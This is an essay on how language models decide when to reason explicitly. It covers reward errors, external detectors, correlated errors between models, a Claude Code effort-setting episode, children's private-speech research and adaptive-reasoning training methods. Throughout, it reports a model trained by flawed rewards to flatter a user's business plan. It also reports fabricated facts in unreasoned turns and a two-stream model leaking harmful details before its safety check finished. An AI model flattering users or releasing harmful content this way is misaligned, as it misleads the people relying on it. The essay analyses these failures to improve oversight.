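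But the argument works only if the reward is wrong very consistently. The model in the earlier example always flatters in direct mode and is candid 60% of the time when it reasons. Suppose the grader passes every candid reply and fails a fraction q of the flattering ones. The average reward is then 1 − q in direct mode and 1 − 0.4q in reasoning mode, a gain of 0.6q. If reasoning carries a penalty of 0.10, it raises the net reward once q exceeds one sixth. Training with a grader that missed four flattering replies out of five would still teach the model to reason about the café, as long as the grader didn't penalise candour. So developers need a reward that catches the error at least some of the time, which they can't count on for errors they haven't thought of.

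Reasoning triggered by a conflict also may not improve the answer. Pennycook et al. (2015) distinguish deliberation that overturns a first answer from deliberation that only rationalises it. Something similar may happen in models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict from a model's internal state at the first thinking token whether it would refuse a request, and later thinking rarely changed the outcome. They add that an early decision is not in itself a failure, because some requests are clear enough to decide immediately.

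Reasoning can also start for reasons unrelated to the fault. If the man with the café plan also asks for the monthly repayments on a loan, the arithmetic may trigger reasoning, and the model may consider the closures while it works out whether he could afford the payments. Anthropic's models also almost always think at high effort, so few cases get no reasoning at that setting, although a model may still stop too soon on one that looks easy. If a customer lowers the effort to save money, more of these cases depend on whether something in them triggers reasoning.

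## The view that the model should not decide alone

If a model is least likely to start explicit reasoning on answers that training wrongly rewarded, one remedy is to have something other than the model start it. Firms often don't let a clerk release a large payment without a second signature, however sure she is that the invoice is genuine. The rule depends on the size of the payment and not on her doubts, so it still works when she is confident but wrong. People who hold this view want a similar safeguard for models wherever a mistake would be serious.

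To compare the options, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misaligned cases. Its trigger fires on 20 of those, and it answers the other 80 in direct mode. Suppose also that reasoning would improve all 80 replies, and that the trigger fires on few ordinary requests, so nearly all the requests get direct answers.

### Reasoning by default

The simplest arrangement is to make the model reason about every request. All 80 missed cases then get some reasoning, but so do nearly 1,000,000 other requests, or about 12,500 for each missed case. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page of specifications that also covers newer models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens each time, the extra reasoning costs two cents per request, or about $20,000 in total and $250 per missed case. This is cheap if the 80 requests are about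 dangerous combinations of medicines, but perhaps not if they are requests for an opinion on a poem.

The delay from reasoning may matter more than the cost. In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) ran a mid-sized open model on a single graphics processor and found that, on a set of harmful requests, reasoning raised the median wait for the first word of the reply from 0.1 to 41.3 seconds. A commercial service would be faster, but every user would still wait longer to benefit 80 of them.

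Anthropic has moved some way towards reasoning by default. Customers could turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below, but according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* they can't in Claude Fable 5. Until recently they could still ask for less thinking in the prompt, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" no longer stops Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. The guide describes thinking as "always on" but says the model determines when and how much to think, so reasoning is not quite compulsory. Even if it were, it might only make a model's flattery of a user better argued.

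### The default effort for Claude Opus 4.6

Whoever sets a default can also get it wrong, as Anthropic found in early 2026 with its programming tool, Claude Code. In February the tool began running Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort. The launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, already advised switching to medium if the model was overthinking a task. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default.

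According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much less delay on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling people they could change the setting, but most kept the medium default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff". A small average loss in the tests could have hidden large losses on the few tasks that most needed reasoning.

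Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, made the most detailed complaint, based on an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions. TechRadar used her conclusion as the title of its article, *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. She dated the decline to February, before the change, so lower effort can't explain everything she reported. Anthropic also found two other faults, including a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions from 26 March.

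Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user provide smaller but more direct evidence about the trigger. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described them on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. Every request was sent at high effort. The model did no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget. One person replied that it made a huge difference, and another still got poor results.

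Five transcripts suggest that a high effort setting doesn't guarantee reasoning where it is needed if the model decides turn by turn whether to reason. A user sent them in because they had gone wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is or that reasoning would have prevented the errors.

### Reasoning on a random sample

A cheaper option is to force reasoning on a random share of the requests that the model would otherwise answer directly. At 5%, the model reasons about roughly 50,000 extra requests, including about 4 of the 80 missed cases. The total cost falls from $20,000 to $1,000, but the cost per missed case is still $250, because a random sample contains missed cases at about the same rate as the full set of requests.

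Random sampling gives poor protection, since 76 of the 80 cases still get no reasoning. Its main benefit is that it gives developers a representative sample of what the trigger skips, because the selection doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If they compare the direct and reasoned answers in the sample and find 4 misaligned cases, they can multiply by 20 and estimate that the trigger missed 80. With only 4 cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 200. After ten million requests, they would have about 40 cases, which would narrow the range to roughly 60 to 110 per million.

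Sampling works best on faults that recur. A 5% sample has a less than 2% chance of missing all 80 cases, so developers would probably learn of the problem within the first million requests. They could then train the trigger on the cases they found. But the sample has a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs only once.

Someone also has to recognise the misaligned answers, which means comparing 50,000 pairs of replies. Most teams can't do that much by hand, and a grader that rates flattering replies higher would not help.

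### A separate detector

A detector outside the model can read every request and force reasoning on those it flags. It might be a small classifier, another language model or a simple rule. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan for a router that would send conversations to a reasoning model when the company's system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the person had chosen. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing the router on "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). This trigger responds to the topic, so it can fire even when the reply would be easy for the model. But it would probably ignore the man with the café plan, since he isn't distressed.

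Suppose a second detector is no better than the model's own trigger and finds 20 of the 100 misaligned cases. It also flags about 5% of ordinary requests, so it requires roughly 50,000 reasoned answers, the same as the random sample. If its errors are independent of the trigger's, it finds 20% of the 80 cases the trigger missed, which is 16. That is four times as many as the sample finds for the same money, and the price per case falls to about $60.

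If the errors are correlated, more of the detector's 20 finds are cases that the trigger had already caught. With a correlation of ρ between the two,

new cases found = 16 × (1 − ρ).

| Correlation | Finds the trigger had already made | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.77 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Above a correlation of 0.75, this detector would be worse than choosing requests at random.

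The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It is the average correlation between the models' errors, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The paper describes the three models as, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Forecasting errors are not the same as failures to flag a request, so the correlation between a trigger and a detector could be quite different, but buying the detector from another company doesn't make it independent.

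Better detectors may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, especially in models trained to follow instructions. A developer who replaces a weak detector with a stronger one may therefore catch more hard cases but also get a detector whose errors are more correlated with the main model's. If both models also learned from people who like encouragement, neither is likely to flag flattery.

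Using different information is probably a more reliable way to make a check independent than using a different model. For the invoice with a new bank account number, the payment software can compare the number with the one on file and make the model reason whenever it has changed. This rule will flag many honest changes, but its errors don't depend on how routine the invoice looks. However, someone has to think of the danger beforehand.

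At the other extreme, *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts a model's errors from the probabilities that model assigns to the words of the prompt. The method takes little compute and works before the model has written anything. But it depends on how the model reads the request, and a familiar question about a café would probably look ordinary by that measure too.

Showing a detector the draft answer as well as the request can help, even if the detector is a copy of the same model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct when the errors appear to be someone else's. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A copy that received the draft as another writer's work might well catch the leap-year mistake. It would be less useful for the café, because it would judge advice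 by the same standards. The user would also have to wait for the check before seeing any reply.

### Reasoning while answering

Yakushev and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of reasoning while removing most of the wait. Without extra training, they had one model write two streams at once, a private one for reasoning and a public one for the reply. Each stream can draw on the other's latest words because the software rearranges the positions of the text so that the model processes both streams as one continuous sequence. After every 20 tokens of reasoning or at the end of a paragraph, whichever comes first, the software inserts a question about whether the thoughts so far are enough to continue the reply. If the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the reply pauses while the reasoning continues.

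On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B, the model tested most closely, solved 53% of the problems when it reasoned first, 49% with the two streams and 20% in direct mode. With the two streams, someone listening through a speech system would have waited about 5 seconds for the first word instead of 32 minutes, although the pauses still added up to about 8 minutes. The method reduces waiting time more than computation, because the model reasons about every request.

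The researchers also tried the method on 200 harmful requests. Without special instructions, the two-stream model gave harmful help on 10% of them. In one of the 19 failures that the researchers classified, the reply had already sent harmful text by the time the reasoning concluded that the request was unsafe, which they call a race condition. In 13 cases, the reasoning recalled technical details to judge how dangerous the request was, and the reply, which was running alongside it, then presented those details as the answer.

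An instruction to check safety before replying reduced harmful answers to 0.5%, compared with none when the same check came before the whole reply. But it also raised the median wait for the first word to 22 seconds, most of the way back to the ordinary sequence's 32. For highly sensitive uses, the researchers recommend starting the safety check before the reply, which would again make people wait.

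This arrangement ensures that reasoning starts, but the model still decides whether the reply should wait for it. When the researchers reworded the question so that "yes" meant pausing, the model paused more often, which suggests a general bias towards "yes". A late objection also matters more for actions the model can't take back, such as a payment, than for what it says. If it has begun to praise the café plan, it can still bring up the three closures in its next sentence. A system could let the model talk while it reasons and hold back any payment or deletion until the reasoning has finished.

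### The reply from supporters of a learned trigger

Supporters of a learned trigger can argue that reasoning by default uses more resources and that an outside detector may miss the same hard cases as the model. A detector that reads only the request may also lack information that a trigger inside the model could use, such as a conflict represented in the model's internal state but absent from the text.

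They can also argue for improving the direct answer instead of forcing reasoning, as OpenAI did. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* reports on an update of 5 October 2025, weeks after the router was introduced. OpenAI said that GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, now handled questions about distress as well as the reasoning model did, and the router began sending sensitive messages to Instant. If OpenAI's tests were right, reasoning no longer improved the answers, so the wait was not justified. However, OpenAI could make this change only because it already knew which conversations were going wrong.

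The cost argument is weakest against a narrow rule. If one request in 100 asks the model to make a payment or delete something, requiring reasoning for all of those adds at most 10,000 reasoned answers, or about $200 at the price used above. The model would then reason about every missed case among them, without a detector having to identify them. A rule like this would not help the man with the café plan, because he only asks for an opinion.

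## Whether children reserve self-talk for difficult and unfamiliar tasks

Nobody gives five-year-olds a rule about when to talk themselves through a puzzle. If they still save self-talk for the tasks that need it, at least one kind of learner learns when to talk through a problem without outside control, and developers have some reason to hope that models can too. The comparison is less encouraging if children also talk through easy tasks and fall silent on many hard ones.

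Vygotsky reported that when children ran into an obstacle during a task, the share of their speech that was private, or addressed to themselves, "nearly doubled" compared with control observations and with Piaget's figures. But this share can double without any increase in self-talk. Suppose a child makes 10 remarks to herself and 30 to other people while a task is going smoothly, so that 25% of her speech is private. If an obstacle then absorbs her and she makes only 10 remarks to other people and still 10 to herself, the private share rises to 50%. Later researchers have used both shares and rates per minute, and the choice affects whether self-talk appears to increase with difficulty.

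### Difficult tasks and unfamiliar ones

Duncan and Pratt (1997), in *Microgenetic Change in the Quantity and Quality of Preschoolers' Private Speech*, filmed 40 Canadian children, aged about five and a half, doing two kinds of task. In one, the child folded paper into a simple object and could consult a finished model and a series of half-finished ones. In the other, the child arranged picture cards into a story. The experimenter did some practice items with each child, then sat behind a screen at the other end of the room while the child worked alone. He didn't ask the children to talk. A remark counted as private if it involved neither eye contact nor interaction with him.

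Each child came to three sessions, usually a few days apart. The first contained easy and difficult items. In the second and third, the children repeated the difficult items and also did new ones. The table gives the average share of the children's speech that was private and their average score.

| Session and items | Folding: private share | Folding: score | Stories: private share | Stories: correct |
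|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easy | 17% | 73% | 17% | 65% |
| 1, difficult | 43% | 43% | 35% | 31% |
| 2, difficult items repeated | 25% | 58% | 22% | 38% |
| 2, new | 45% | 31% | 37% | 45% |
| 3, difficult items repeated | 27% | 65% | 10% | 43% |
| 3, new | 46% | 54% | 38% | 43% |

In every session and for both tasks, the share of speech that was private was higher on difficult items than on easy ones, and higher on new items than on repeated ones. It fell when the children repeated the same difficult items. The further fall for stories, from 22% to 10%, was not quite statistically significant.

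Duncan and Pratt suggest that the children talked to themselves less because practice had made the repeated items easier. That fits the paper-folding, where scores on those items rose from 43% to 65%. It fits the stories less well, because the improvement there was not statistically significant and self-talk seems to have followed novelty more than difficulty. In the third session the children got 43% of both the repeated and the new stories right, yet the private share was 10% on the repeated ones and 38% on the new ones. In the second session they did slightly better on the new stories but still talked to themselves more on them.

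The children had gone quiet on familiar stories that they still got wrong more than half the time, which suggests that self-talk doesn't always appear where it is needed. An AI model might similarly pay a routine-looking invoice without checking the account number. But Duncan and Pratt point out that a practised task may become automatic, so that the child carries it out in her head. The children may also have been bored, since they could take their paper objects home but had nothing to keep from the stories. Each child did only two stories of each type per session, so the scores are rough.

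Practice with one item did not reduce self-talk on similar ones. The share of self-talk on difficult or new paper-folding items was 43%, 45% and 46% in the three sessions, even though the children had practiced folding a good deal by the third.

Using shares is also a problem here because the children called the experimenter whenever they finished an item. If the observer counted those calls as social speech, private speech would tend to make up a smaller share on quick items, because the child had little time to say anything besides the call. For example, if a child makes one remark to herself and one call, her private share is 50%. If the item takes three times as long and she makes three remarks to herself before the call, the share rises to 75%, although she talks to herself at the same rate.

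Duncan and Pratt also recorded when the self-talk happened. Overall, only about a fifth of private remarks began before the action they accompanied, and nearly all the rest came during or after it. The share that came before the action was larger on harder or newer items. In the third session, it was 37% on new folding items and 19% on repeated ones, and for stories it was 35% and 11%. So the children did more of their talking in advance when the task was unfamiliar, as a model in reasoning mode reasons before it answers. But most of their self-talk was closer to a running commentary. A child who folds a corner the wrong way can see the mistake and start talking then, whereas a model that has already chosen direct mode can't start reasoning when it makes a mistake.

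### A steady rise or a peak

Duncan and Pratt compared two kinds of item at a time, so their results can show that self-talk rises with difficulty but not whether it keeps rising. Vygotsky wrote as though it does keep rising. Other psychologists have argued from his theory that self-talk should peak on tasks at or slightly beyond the child's current ability, because children don't need it for easy tasks and it doesn't help them with hopeless ones. A child who talked most on tasks near the limit of their ability would resemble a model that follows the decision rule.

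Behrend, Rosengren and Perlmutter found such a peak in 1989 among two- to five-year-olds who solved puzzles alone or with a parent. Their puzzles differed in appearance as well as difficulty, so they couldn't test the curve statistically. Fernyhough and Fradley avoided this problem in *Private Speech on an Executive Task* (2005) by using the Tower of London puzzle. A child moves three coloured balls between three pegs of different heights, one ball at a time, until the balls match a target arrangement. A puzzle that needs five moves looks much like one that needs two.

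Fernyhough and Fradley gave 46 English children aged five and six four puzzles, which needed at least 2, 3, 4 and 5 moves, and another four a week later. They counted remarks per minute. If r₂ to r₅ are the average rates on the four puzzles, two standard sums describe the shape of the curve:

steady rise = 3(r₅ − r₂) + (r₄ − r₃)

peak in the middle = (r₃ + r₄) − (r₂ + r₅)

The first sum is large if speech keeps increasing, and the second is large if children talk more on the middle puzzles than on those at either end. The F statistic compares each sum with how much it varies between children. F was 8.73 for the peak, so that sum was nearly three standard errors from zero, while F was below 1 for the steady rise, whose sum was less than one standard error from zero.

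This is good evidence that speech peaked, but weaker evidence that self-talk did, because the test covered speech of every kind and remarks to the experimenter peaked along with private ones. Perhaps a moderately hard puzzle makes children livelier. But private remarks were much more common, at 2.4 a minute in the first session compared with 0.65 social ones, so they must have contributed most of the peak. The children also always did the puzzles in order of difficulty, so some may have been losing interest by the time they reached the hardest one.

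The experimenter sat nearby and told the children that they could talk aloud if they liked. This probably gave the researchers more speech to count, but it may also have led children to talk when they would normally have kept quiet. The amount of private speech also varied so much between children that the average curve may describe few of them. The standard deviation was about as large as the average in the first session and larger in the second, and five of the 46 children never talked to themselves.

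Counting children instead of remarks gives a different curve. These are the numbers for the first session, in which a puzzle counted as solved if the child used the fewest possible moves and broke no rules.

| Moves needed | Talked about the task, solved it | Talked about the task, failed | Silent, solved it | Silent, failed | Only other speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
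| 3 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 7 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Twelve children talked to themselves about the task on the easiest puzzle, which required two moves. The number rose to 26 on the three-move puzzle and then barely changed, with 27 and 25 on the two harder ones. This count is closer to a model's thinking rate than remarks per minute is, because it records whether a child talked about the task at all. On the easiest puzzle, the most common outcome by far was solving it in silence. On the hardest, the most common outcome was talking about the task and failing, but only by a margin of one child.

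The counts support the claim that children talk to themselves more often on harder puzzles, but not the claim that they do so only on hard ones. Twelve children talked to themselves while working on a puzzle that nearly everyone solved, and 20 said nothing on the hardest one. Eight of those 20 failed. These eight are the closest the experiment comes to showing children who needed self-talk and didn't use it, although talking might not have helped them, and some may have been talking silently.

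Younger children do not reliably talk to themselves more when a task gets harder. Researchers in Brisbane gave 77 three- and four-year-olds two Duplo models to copy, a garden with 10 pieces and a house with 15. The children made more remarks per minute on the house, 7.7 compared with 5.4, but neither the rate of private speech nor its share of all speech rose by a statistically significant amount. In a card game where they had to switch from sorting by colour to sorting by shape, they talked more to the adults and the private share of their speech fell, so young children can also respond to difficulty by turning to someone else.

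In older children, Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010), in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*, found that self-talk rose more steadily with difficulty. They gave Tower of London puzzles to seven- to ten-year-olds, who had to plan their moves before touching anything. The children talked to themselves on 34% of two-move puzzles, 41% of three-move, 50% of four-move and 60% of five-move ones. But the harder puzzles also took longer. If children made remarks at random at a constant rate, the whole increase would appear if five-move puzzles took 2.2 times as long as two-move ones. Five moves may also be only moderately hard for a nine-year-old, in which case self-talk could peak on puzzles with more moves.

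These experiments can't easily settle the dispute because few of their tasks were too hard for the children. Just over half of the children in Fernyhough and Fradley's study solved the hardest puzzle, and the Brisbane researchers left out the hardest stage of the card game because fewer than half of the children reached it. There is fairly strong evidence that children talk to themselves more on moderately hard tasks than on very easy ones, at least from the age of five, but it is much less certain whether they stop when a task is hopeless.

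### Whether the talking helps

Self-talk might accompany effort without contributing to it. In Fernyhough and Fradley's experiment, the more often children talked aloud about the task, the faster they tended to finish the first set of puzzles (a correlation of −0.38 with total time). Their self-talk did not predict how they did a week later, and its relationship with speed was not statistically significant at any single level of difficulty. These correlations can't show whether self-talk helps, because children who are good at the puzzles may also be more inclined to talk about them.

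A more direct test is to stop children from talking to themselves. Psychologists do this with articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats a word continuously and so can't easily use speech for anything else, aloud or silently. Lidstone and colleagues had children say "Monday" once a second while they worked on the Tower of London. Any second task is distracting, so the researchers compared this with tapping a foot at the same rate.

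In Lidstone and colleagues' first experiment, 30 children did the puzzle in the usual way, and saying "Monday" made no difference to how many puzzles they solved. When the researchers went back to the recordings, they found that the children had started moving the discs after about three seconds, however hard the puzzle was, and had talked to themselves on only 7% of puzzles while tapping. They concluded that the children hadn't been planning and so had little use for self-talk.

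They tested this explanation on another 30 children. Before touching each puzzle, the children had to say how many moves it would take, and then they demonstrated the moves. This time they talked to themselves on 47% of puzzles while tapping, and they solved fewer puzzles when they had to say "Monday" (F = 10.55). A combined analysis confirmed that the effect of saying "Monday" differed between the two experiments.

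The second experiment is the better evidence that self-talk helps, but saying "Monday" may have been a harder second task than tapping. The children slipped up in saying the word on about 20% of puzzles, compared with only 9% for tapping. Any extra difficulty could have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to self-talk. However, the children who talked most while tapping lost the most from suppression on four-move puzzles, as one would expect if suppression blocked something they relied on. There was no significant relationship at the other three levels.

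The comparison between the two experiments is the best evidence here that children's self-talk depends on how much it helps. Children who weren't planning rarely talked and did no worse when their speech was blocked, while those who had to plan talked on nearly half of the puzzles and did worse when they couldn't speak. The two groups solved almost the same proportion of puzzles while tapping, 66.6% and 67.1%, so their overall failure rate can't explain why one talked so much more, but the benefit of talking could. However, each group had only 30 children, and having to plan also gave the second group time when they could do nothing with their hands.

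The same result weakens the idea that children save verbal thinking for hard problems. Suppression lowered scores by about the same amount at every level of difficulty, including the two-move puzzles, where the children talked audibly least, so they were probably using inner speech on those. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough warn that an outwardly silent child could be using inner speech all the time. Many of the 30 younger children who solved Fernyhough and Fradley's easiest puzzle in silence may have been using it too. If so, harder puzzles mainly made their reasoning audible. In Brisbane, the children's private speech was likewise less muttered and more out loud on the Duplo house than on the garden. A model in direct mode has no close equivalent to inner speech.

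Other suppression experiments give conflicting results on how much planning depends on speech. *Inner Speech and Executive Functioning* cites two in which blocking inner speech harmed planning no more than interfering with non-verbal processing did. In one of them, Phillips and colleagues tested young adults on a five-disc version of the puzzle. Suppression made them faster and no less accurate, according to Lidstone and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues found that teenagers needed more moves when they had to repeat a word, but the study had no non-verbal second task for comparison, so the teenagers may just have been distracted. In *Verbal mediation of cognition in children with Specific Language Impairment* (Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough, 2012), suppression affected children with a language impairment about as much as other children, although the self-talk of those with the impairment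 was less internalised. Planning may rely on speech more in childhood than later, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Older children and adults

Private speech becomes less common as children grow up, but it doesn't disappear. *Self-directed speech and attention deficit hyperactive disorder-like behaviours* (Benfield and Cole, 2025) cites Winsler and Naglieri's finding that between 10% and 30% of people aged 11 to 17 talked to themselves aloud during a cognitive task. Duncan's thesis, *Experimental studies of the forms and functions of private speech*, concludes from three studies of undergraduates that adults do too. Duncan and Cheyne also found that young adults talked to themselves more on a difficult and unfamiliar computer task and less as they practised it, much as the five-year-olds had done with paper-folding.

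In Fernyhough's theory, people who have learned to think silently can go back to speaking aloud when a task demands it. *Private Speech Amount Predicts Memory Performance* (2023) lists occasions when adults do this, including complex cognitive tasks, learning a new manual skill such as making lanyards, and embarrassing social situations. The last of these suggests that task difficulty is not the only trigger.

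Adults may be a better comparison than children for an adaptive model. An adult who starts muttering over a tax return has probably switched from a quieter way of thinking that she uses by default. A five-year-old may mutter over a puzzle because she hasn't yet learned to think silently, so her speech is weaker evidence of what she finds difficult.

Some adults also talk to themselves much more than others. In each of three surveys of 198 adults, Benfield and Cole found that people with more traits typical of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder reported more self-directed speech, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.52. These self-reports may be inaccurate, but they agree with the large differences between children in the laboratory. Self-talk during a task depends partly on the person, so it is an unreliable sign of difficulty unless one knows how much that person normally talks to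 themselves.

### A language model playing a child

One recent experiment resembles a direct test of the comparison between children and models. In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model not trained to reason explicitly, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks. They ran this eight times, letting the model give 20 short responses each time. Two researchers sorted the 509 remarks into ten categories that psychologists use for children's private speech, such as descriptions of the task, plans, commands to oneself and exclamations.

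They then compared how often each category occurred in the language model's remarks and in two samples of children. The correlation was 0.01 with 32 children who had built to match an example with an adult's guidance, and 0.93 with 18 Turkish children who had played freely with blocks. The two samples of children correlated at only 0.13 with each other. Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the type of activity matters more here than whether the speaker is a child or a language model. The 0.93 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because there are only ten categories and one of them, descriptions of the task or surroundings, made up 49% of the model's remarks and was very common among the Turkish children. A category that large can produce much of a correlation by itself.

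The experiment tests whether GPT-4o can imitate the content of children's self-talk. It can't show whether a model allocates self-talk to hard cases, because Liang and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty. The model also had no puzzle to solve, so the amount of talk couldn't be compared with success or failure. And because the prompt set up a scene in which a child would naturally chatter, the model had little opportunity to stay silent.

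Liang and colleagues did vary the load in a small additional test, which asked GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, an even older model, to recall lists in order. With 100 to 300 items, its output included stray remarks such as "as best you can", but it recalled a seven-item list without comment. They consider this preliminary evidence that higher load can bring out self-talk. They don't report how often the remarks occurred or whether recall was any better when they did. The remarks may just be plausible text, since a model that has lost its place in a long list still has to output something.

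### How children might notice difficulty

None of these experiments shows how a child detects that a task is hard. The researchers decided in advance which items were difficult, by counting moves, asking adult judges or using the order of items in an intelligence test, and then recorded how much the children talked. A child might respond to a mistake she has made, to a pause when she can't think of a next move, or to an arrangement she hasn't seen before. The experiments can't separate these possibilities, and each of these cues would miss different hard cases.

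Being able to see the goal may matter a great deal. In paper-folding and the Tower of London, the child could see the finished object or the target arrangement, so she could tell when her own attempt didn't match. The picture stories had no target to compare against. If a child put the cards in a wrong order that made sense to her, nothing on the table showed the mistake. This may partly explain why the private share of speech fell to 10% on repeated stories, while the children were still getting most of them wrong, but stayed at about a quarter on repeated folding items. The explanation is speculative, because Duncan and Pratt didn't vary whether the children could see the answer. If it is right, children are worst at noticing that they need to think when a wrong answer looks complete, and a model that has just praised the café plan is in the same position.

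## Whether training can teach a model when to reason

Researchers can run a language model several times on the same question, both with and without explicit reasoning, measure the gain from reasoning, and train the model to choose the mode that did better. Since 2025 several groups have tried this, mostly with small open models and mathematics problems that a program can mark. Their models usually reason more often on harder problem sets, but there is much less evidence that they identify the individual problems where reasoning would help.

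### Rewards that put a price on reasoning

A model built to reason about everything never answers directly, so it has no direct answers to learn from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, get around this by forcing half of the model's training attempts into direct mode. Each direct answer also earns a small bonus, δ, whether or not it is right. Training moves the model towards direct mode on a question only if

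success rate in direct mode + δ > success rate in reasoning mode,

and if the left-hand side also exceeds the success rate that the model had before training. This is the decision rule again, with δ as the cost of reasoning.

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) first train a model to imitate two others, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly, and to begin each style of response with a different token. They then give it a reward of 1 for a correct brief answer, 1 − γ for a correct reasoned answer and −1 for any wrong answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), *ARM* (2025) lets the model choose among a direct answer, a short chain of thought, program code and a long chain of thought.

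The exact reward matters most for questions that are too hard in either mode. The hopeless question from the decision rule has a success rate of 0.02 in direct mode and 0.05 in reasoning mode. If δ is 0.10, AdaptThink favours direct mode, because 0.02 + 0.10 is more than 0.05. Thinkless reduces the reward for reasoning only when the answer is right, which almost never happens on this question. If γ is 0.2, the average reward is −0.96 in direct mode and −0.91 in reasoning mode, so training favours reasoning.

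The difference in reward can't fully explain why the Thinkless model reasoned more often than the AdaptThink model in the published results. On AIME 2024, Thinkless reasoned about every problem and AdaptThink about 60% of them, according to figures that Kim and colleagues reprint. That gap fits the difference in reward, but when another group used both methods to retrain the same starting models, the thinking rates were almost the same.

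The term "direct" is also slightly misleading in these experiments. The models skip the long block of reasoning but usually still write a short worked solution of several hundred tokens, so the results may not carry over to a model that has to begin with the answer.

### Training only the first token

AdaptThink and Thinkless change how a model answers as well as when it reasons. Kim and colleagues use Root-token Policy Optimization to train almost only the decision whether to reason. The root token is the first one after the marker that opens the reasoning block. A single line break there starts the reasoning, while a double line break leads to an empty block and then the answer.

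1. **Paired answers.** The model answers mathematics questions in both modes, and a program keeps only the correct answers.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on about 20,000 of these answers from each mode. This teaches it to produce either kind on cue. The researchers stop if its ordinary accuracy moves too far from where it began.
3. **Balanced sampling.** They choose about 1,000 questions, with equal numbers of easy and hard ones, and leave out those on which reasoning succeeds less than a quarter of the time. The model attempts each question 16 times, eight in each mode.
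4. **Reward.** Every attempt earns the number of correct answers that its mode achieved on that question. A wrong direct answer therefore still earns 7 if the other seven direct answers were right.
5. **Standardisation.** Within each mode, the software subtracts the average reward across the batch of questions and divides by the standard deviation.
6. **Update.** A positive score makes the first token of that attempt more probable on that question, and a negative score makes it less probable. The update ignores all later tokens.

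Here is a small example with invented results, using three questions and four attempts in each mode.

| Question | Direct: correct | Reasoned: correct | Direct score | Reasoned score | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.37 | 0.71 | Direct mode |
| Hard | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.39 | 0.71 | Reasoning |
| Hopeless | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.98 | −1.41 | Direct mode |

The direct counts average 1.67 with a standard deviation of 1.70, so the easy question's direct score is (4 − 1.67) / 1.70 = 1.37. The reasoned counts average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the model starts out equally likely to choose either mode, each update moves it towards the mode with the higher score, and all three results agree with the decision rule.

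For the hopeless question, where both scores are negative, the direction of the update depends on the model's starting odds of choosing to reason. A negative score penalises a token more strongly when that token is already improbable. If the model already chose reasoning more than about 59% of the time on this question, the update would favour reasoning instead.

Kim and colleagues also try to give direct mode a slight advantage by multiplying each direct reward by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of attempts per question. This has practically no effect, because the average and standard deviation of the direct rewards grow by the same factor, which step 5 cancels. In the example, n is 8, so the direct counts become 4.5, 1.125 and 0, but the standardised scores are still 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. AdaptThink's δ doesn't cancel, because it is an added amount and AdaptThink compares the two modes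 directly.

Without the bonus, the update doesn't account for how many tokens each mode uses. The standardised scores in each mode add up to zero over the batch, so if the model starts out equally likely to choose either mode, the pushes towards direct mode and towards reasoning always balance, however much reasoning helps overall. Suppose direct mode gets 2, 1 and 0 of 4 attempts right on three questions, and reasoning gets 4, 4 and 3. Reasoning helps on every question, but the first has a direct score of 1.22 and a reasoned score of 0.71, so the update favours direct mode there even though reasoning would double the success rate.

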